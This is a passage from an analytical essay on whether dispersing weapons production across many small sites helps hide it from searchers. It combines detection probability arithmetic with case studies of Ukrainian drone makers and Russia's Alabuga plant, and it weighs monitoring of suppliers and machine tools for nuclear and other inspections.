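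Most programmes would face both kinds of risk. If each small site carried a 0.5 percent risk of detection from its physical traces and 1 percent from people and purchases, searchers would have a 14 percent chance of finding at least one site if there were ten, and a 53 percent chance if there were fifty. A state could therefore benefit from moderate dispersal but be worse off if it spread production over many more sites.

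### When one leak exposes every site

Finding one site can help searchers find the others if the sites share a supplier, a paymaster or a design. For example, analysts recognised North Korea's new hall at Yongbyon partly because it resembled the one at Kangson. The formula doesn't account for this, because it assumes that each site is found independently.

A single document could also list every site. Suppose ten sites each have a 0.5 percent chance of discovery, and such a document has a separate 10 percent chance of leaking. The possibility of a leak raises the chance of finding at least one site from 5 percent to 14 percent, and the chance of finding all ten from practically zero to 10 percent. A state can limit how many people know the whole plan, but someone still has to coordinate the sites.

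Shared risks can make discovery of a programme less likely. Suppose each of ten sites has a 5 percent chance of discovery, but searchers will find either all of them or none. Their chance of finding anything is then 5 percent, compared with about 40 percent if each site's discovery were independent of the others.

### Discovering a programme and locating all of it

Dispersal hides capacity much better than it hides the existence of a programme. If there is one plant with a 40 percent chance of discovery, searchers will find 40 percent of the capacity on average. If there are ten equal sites, each with a 4 percent chance of discovery, searchers have a 34 percent chance of finding at least one, but on average they will find only 4 percent of the capacity. With fifty equal sites at 5 percent each, they will probably discover the programme but miss about 95 percent of its capacity.

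How many plants inspectors need to find depends on their goal. Finding one undeclared enrichment plant could be enough to show that an NPT member has broken its safeguards agreement, and it would give inspectors grounds to demand wider access. Estimating the state's stockpile or ending its production requires finding the other plants too. If ten plants each made one significant quantity a year and inspectors found three, the state could still make enough material for seven bombs a year.

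### Ukraine's dispersed drone production

The war between Russia and Ukraine is a test of dispersal under attack. Ukraine makes drones at many sites, some of them very small, while Russia assembles its Geran attack drones, which are based on Iran's Shahed, at Alabuga, a large and conspicuous complex.

Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026) puts Ukrainian output at 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025. Meduza's *Why Ukraine’s defense industry may have hit a ceiling* (2026) reported in November that the country still expected to make about 7 million in 2026. The early figures are uncertain, since The Kyiv Independent gives only 300,000 for 2023, but every account shows rapid growth. Most of the drones are small first-person-view (FPV) models, which a pilot steers using an onboard camera.

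President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine had about 450 drone companies, 40 to 50 of them top-tier, according to Ukrinform's *Zelensky*. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) lists more than 160 makers of FPV drones, with a combined capacity of over 8 million a year. Production is more concentrated than these counts suggest. The Kyiv Independent reports that one company, TAF Industries, makes over 80,000 drones a month. That is nearly a million a year, or about 14 percent of the total expected for 2026.

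Home workshops are at the other extreme, and many of them grew out of volunteer fundraising. *Game of drones* (2025), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, says these workshops reduce the risk of losing factories to air strikes but make quality uneven. Ukraine's drone forces were using more than 250 models, built in different ways and to different standards.

Fire Point, which makes long-range attack drones, has deliberately spread its work over more than 50 sites. DroneXL (2026) reports that its chief designer said in March it was making about 200 drones a day. That averages about four a day per site, but the sites are not all small. Journalists visiting one of its covert factories in August 2025 found a sprawling warehouse with dozens of finished drones (Arab News, *This Ukrainian startup makes drones and soon, cruise missiles*, 2025).

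Russia has still found some of these plants. *Flamingo missile manufacturer tells about losses and pressure on Ukraine's defense industry* (Komersant Ukrainian, 2025) reports that Fire Point had lost two large facilities by December 2025 but said it had delivered every contract on time. If the company had 50 sites, those two would be 4 percent of them, but probably a larger share of capacity because of their size. Fire Point has an interest in sounding resilient, but its reported drone output doubled between August 2025 and March 2026.

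Production of its Flamingo cruise missile was easier to disrupt. Zelensky said that a Russian strike had destroyed one large production line, which the company then moved and restarted (*Russia destroyed Flamingo production line with missiles*). He confirmed that the strike had delayed production (The Kyiv Independent, *Russian strike temporarily delayed Flamingo missile production, Zelensky says*).

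Known losses are a minimum, because Ukraine doesn't announce every successful strike. Velhan reports in *Russia destroys major drone manufacturing plant in Ukraine* that Russia destroyed the main plant supplying Lasar's Group, a National Guard drone unit. The fire burned about $35 million of equipment, and officials disclosed the loss only months later. There is also no public count of the sites that Russia has located but not attacked.

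Employees can reveal even a well-hidden site. In September 2026 Ukraine's security service accused a worker at a drone plant in the Lviv region of sending Russian intelligence the location of its workshops and the staff's working hours, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal (2026). Very small workshops can be found too. Russia's security service, the FSB, says it arrested a man in Crimea who had four 3D printers, 22 drones and more than 200 parts, Krylova (2026) reports in the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. The FSB does not say how it found him, but it also accuses him of reporting Russian troop movements to a Ukrainian handler, so those contacts may have exposed him instead of the workshop.

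Dispersal also puts civilians at risk of dying in Russian attacks, because many companies hide among them. Meduza reports that property owners are reluctant to rent out buildings that could become targets, which makes it harder to find new sites. Some companies are now setting up production abroad.

### Russia's plant at Alabuga

The Alabuga drone factory has never been hard to find. Russia itself has publicised it, and CSIS's *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory* (2026) uses satellite images to trace its growth from two unfinished buildings in late 2021 to as many as 116 buildings on 2.8 square kilometres. Finished housing could hold about 20,000 workers.

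The images also helped analysts identify which buildings belonged to the drone plant. In early 2025 Russia extended the plant's security wall around two new buildings, which suggested they were now being used for production. An earth-covered bunker nearby may store warheads. In a November 2023 image, snow covered every visible building except the two where workers made Shahed-type drones, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Satellite imagery update on Alabuga Shahed 136 drone factory*. Heat from inside had apparently melted the snow on their roofs.

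Other details came from documents. The Institute for Science and International Security reports that internal Alabuga papers identified one building as an engine factory. In September, leaked documents from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, described a carbon-fibre plant that could supply bodies for another 28,000 drones a year, according to *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026).

Even so, Alabuga's output is uncertain. CSIS cites reports of more than 5,500 drones a month but notes that images alone cannot confirm a production rate. The leaked documents reportedly describe the extra 28,000 drones as a 78 percent increase, which implies existing output of only about 3,000 a month. NV's *Russia moves some Shahed production underground at Alabuga* (2026) cites a German newspaper's figure of up to 11,000 a month for the expanded site, but that is capacity and includes Gerbera drones,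 cheaper models that Russia also uses as decoys. The three figures are therefore not directly comparable. Analysts know the location of nearly every building but still have to rely on other sources to estimate output.

Ukraine knows where Alabuga is but has not been able to stop production there. A drone strike damaged workers' dormitories in April 2024, and Russia had repaired them by September. The zone grew by 340 hectares in the year to May 2026, according to Ukrinform's *Alabuga Special Economic Zone, where Russia manufactures Shaheds, expands by 340 hectares* (2026). The site is about 1,100 kilometres from the Ukrainian border, and Russia has been adding structures to protect it from drones and missiles.

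Ukraine has also found smaller Russian plants. Its military intelligence service named 20 companies involved in making the Molniya drone, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Molniya Drone Family Expands*, and Ukrainian forces struck a plant in Taganrog that made it. A drone centre in the Ryazan region was even easier to identify, because a regional official had publicly confirmed that it existed, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine hit Russian drone factory hidden near Moscow*.

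Russia is now moving some of Alabuga's production underground and dispersing supporting facilities. NV reports that an independent analyst estimated from satellite images that the underground workshops already covered about 42,000 square metres. The construction was visible from above, as it is with nuclear tunnels.

Dispersal has probably helped Ukraine keep producing, since no single strike has stopped most of its output. But the comparison with Alabuga can't show how much, because both countries have increased production and they differ in their air defences, the weapons they can use against each other's factories, and the distances involved. Ukraine knows where Russia's large plant at Alabuga is but has been unable to destroy it.

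### Why drones are a poor guide to fissile material

Drone makers use motors, batteries, cameras and electronics that also have many civilian uses. OSW reports that Ukraine imported nearly 600,000 complete light drones from China in 2024. A company that loses a workshop can buy more parts and rent another building. An enrichment programme needs uranium, which far fewer organisations handle. It also leaves particles that inspectors may find years after it has left a site.

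Ukraine also has no need to hide that it makes drones. It publishes its production totals and tries to conceal only the locations. If Russia finds one workshop in fifty, Ukraine loses perhaps 2 percent of its capacity, whereas finding one site in fifty could be enough for inspectors to reveal a state's secret nuclear programme.

A nuclear programme also has less reason to spread out. A small enrichment plant already fits in one ordinary warehouse, so splitting it across fifty sites would add transport and staff without hiding it much better. Biological weapons are closer to drones, because making them takes ordinary equipment and no scarce feedstock, but a state would still have to hide the whole programme.

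### Monitoring shared inputs

If searchers can't find every site, they could watch for something that all the sites need. Suppose ten sites each have a 0.5 percent chance of discovery but depend on one supplier, which searchers have an independent 30 percent chance of identifying. Looking for the supplier as well as the sites raises the chance of discovering the programme from about 5 percent to about 33 percent, and the supplier's delivery records might then reveal the sites.

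Monitoring purchases works best for inputs with few legitimate buyers, such as uranium and centrifuge parts. It is much less useful for small electric motors and batteries, because monitors would have to sort through purchases by toy makers, farmers and hobbyists.

Ukraine's trade data illustrate the uses and limits of monitoring common parts. OSW found that Polish drone exports to Ukraine rose from €139 million in 2023 to €482 million in 2024, and that most of the drones and parts Ukraine imported came through third countries. An outsider could infer that Ukraine was using many more drones, but not where anyone was building them. The data might not even reveal a change in supply. In May 2025 Zelensky said China had stopped deliveries, but Ukrainian customs figures did not support this claim.

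Specialised parts are better candidates for monitoring. Ukrainian military intelligence says that Russia's newer jet-powered drones depend entirely on Chinese turbojet engines, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month to outrun Ukraine's interceptors*. These engines have far fewer buyers than batteries do. But monitoring them works only if the supplier's government will share sales records or restrict sales, and that government may support the buyer.

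### Monitoring the machines that make the parts

A more intrusive option would be to monitor industrial 3D printers and machine tools. Manufacturers could register each buyer, record what each machine makes, or disable a machine if someone moves it without permission. This might reveal a workshop even if it never buys a suspicious finished part.

Owners would object that the records could expose their designs. The status-only reports that Goldston and colleagues proposed for enrichment plants would reveal less, but they are harder to arrange for a 3D printer. Software can check an enrichment plant against its declared limit, but a general-purpose machine has no comparable definition of normal use, so the software would have to recognise a weapon part among countless legitimate shapes. If it checked a million machines and wrongly flagged one in a thousand each year, investigators would have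 to question a thousand innocent owners annually.

The system would also be open to abuse. A government could use it to watch political opponents or pass a company's designs to a competitor, and an exporting country could threaten to switch off another country's factories. In wartime, a register of machines and their addresses would be a list of targets. Anyone who stole a national register could locate every company's workshops, whereas the worker in Lviv allegedly revealed those of only one company.

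Monitoring by a national government would be better at finding private groups than state programmes, because a government making weapons in secret could exempt its own machines. Checking governments would require an international body with access to factories worldwide, which states are unlikely to accept when they have not agreed even to routine inspections of biological laboratories. A narrower rule would let inspectors request machine records from a site they already had good reason to suspect. It would do little to find hidden workshops, but it could help establish what a suspect workshop had made without putting every other owner under surveillance.
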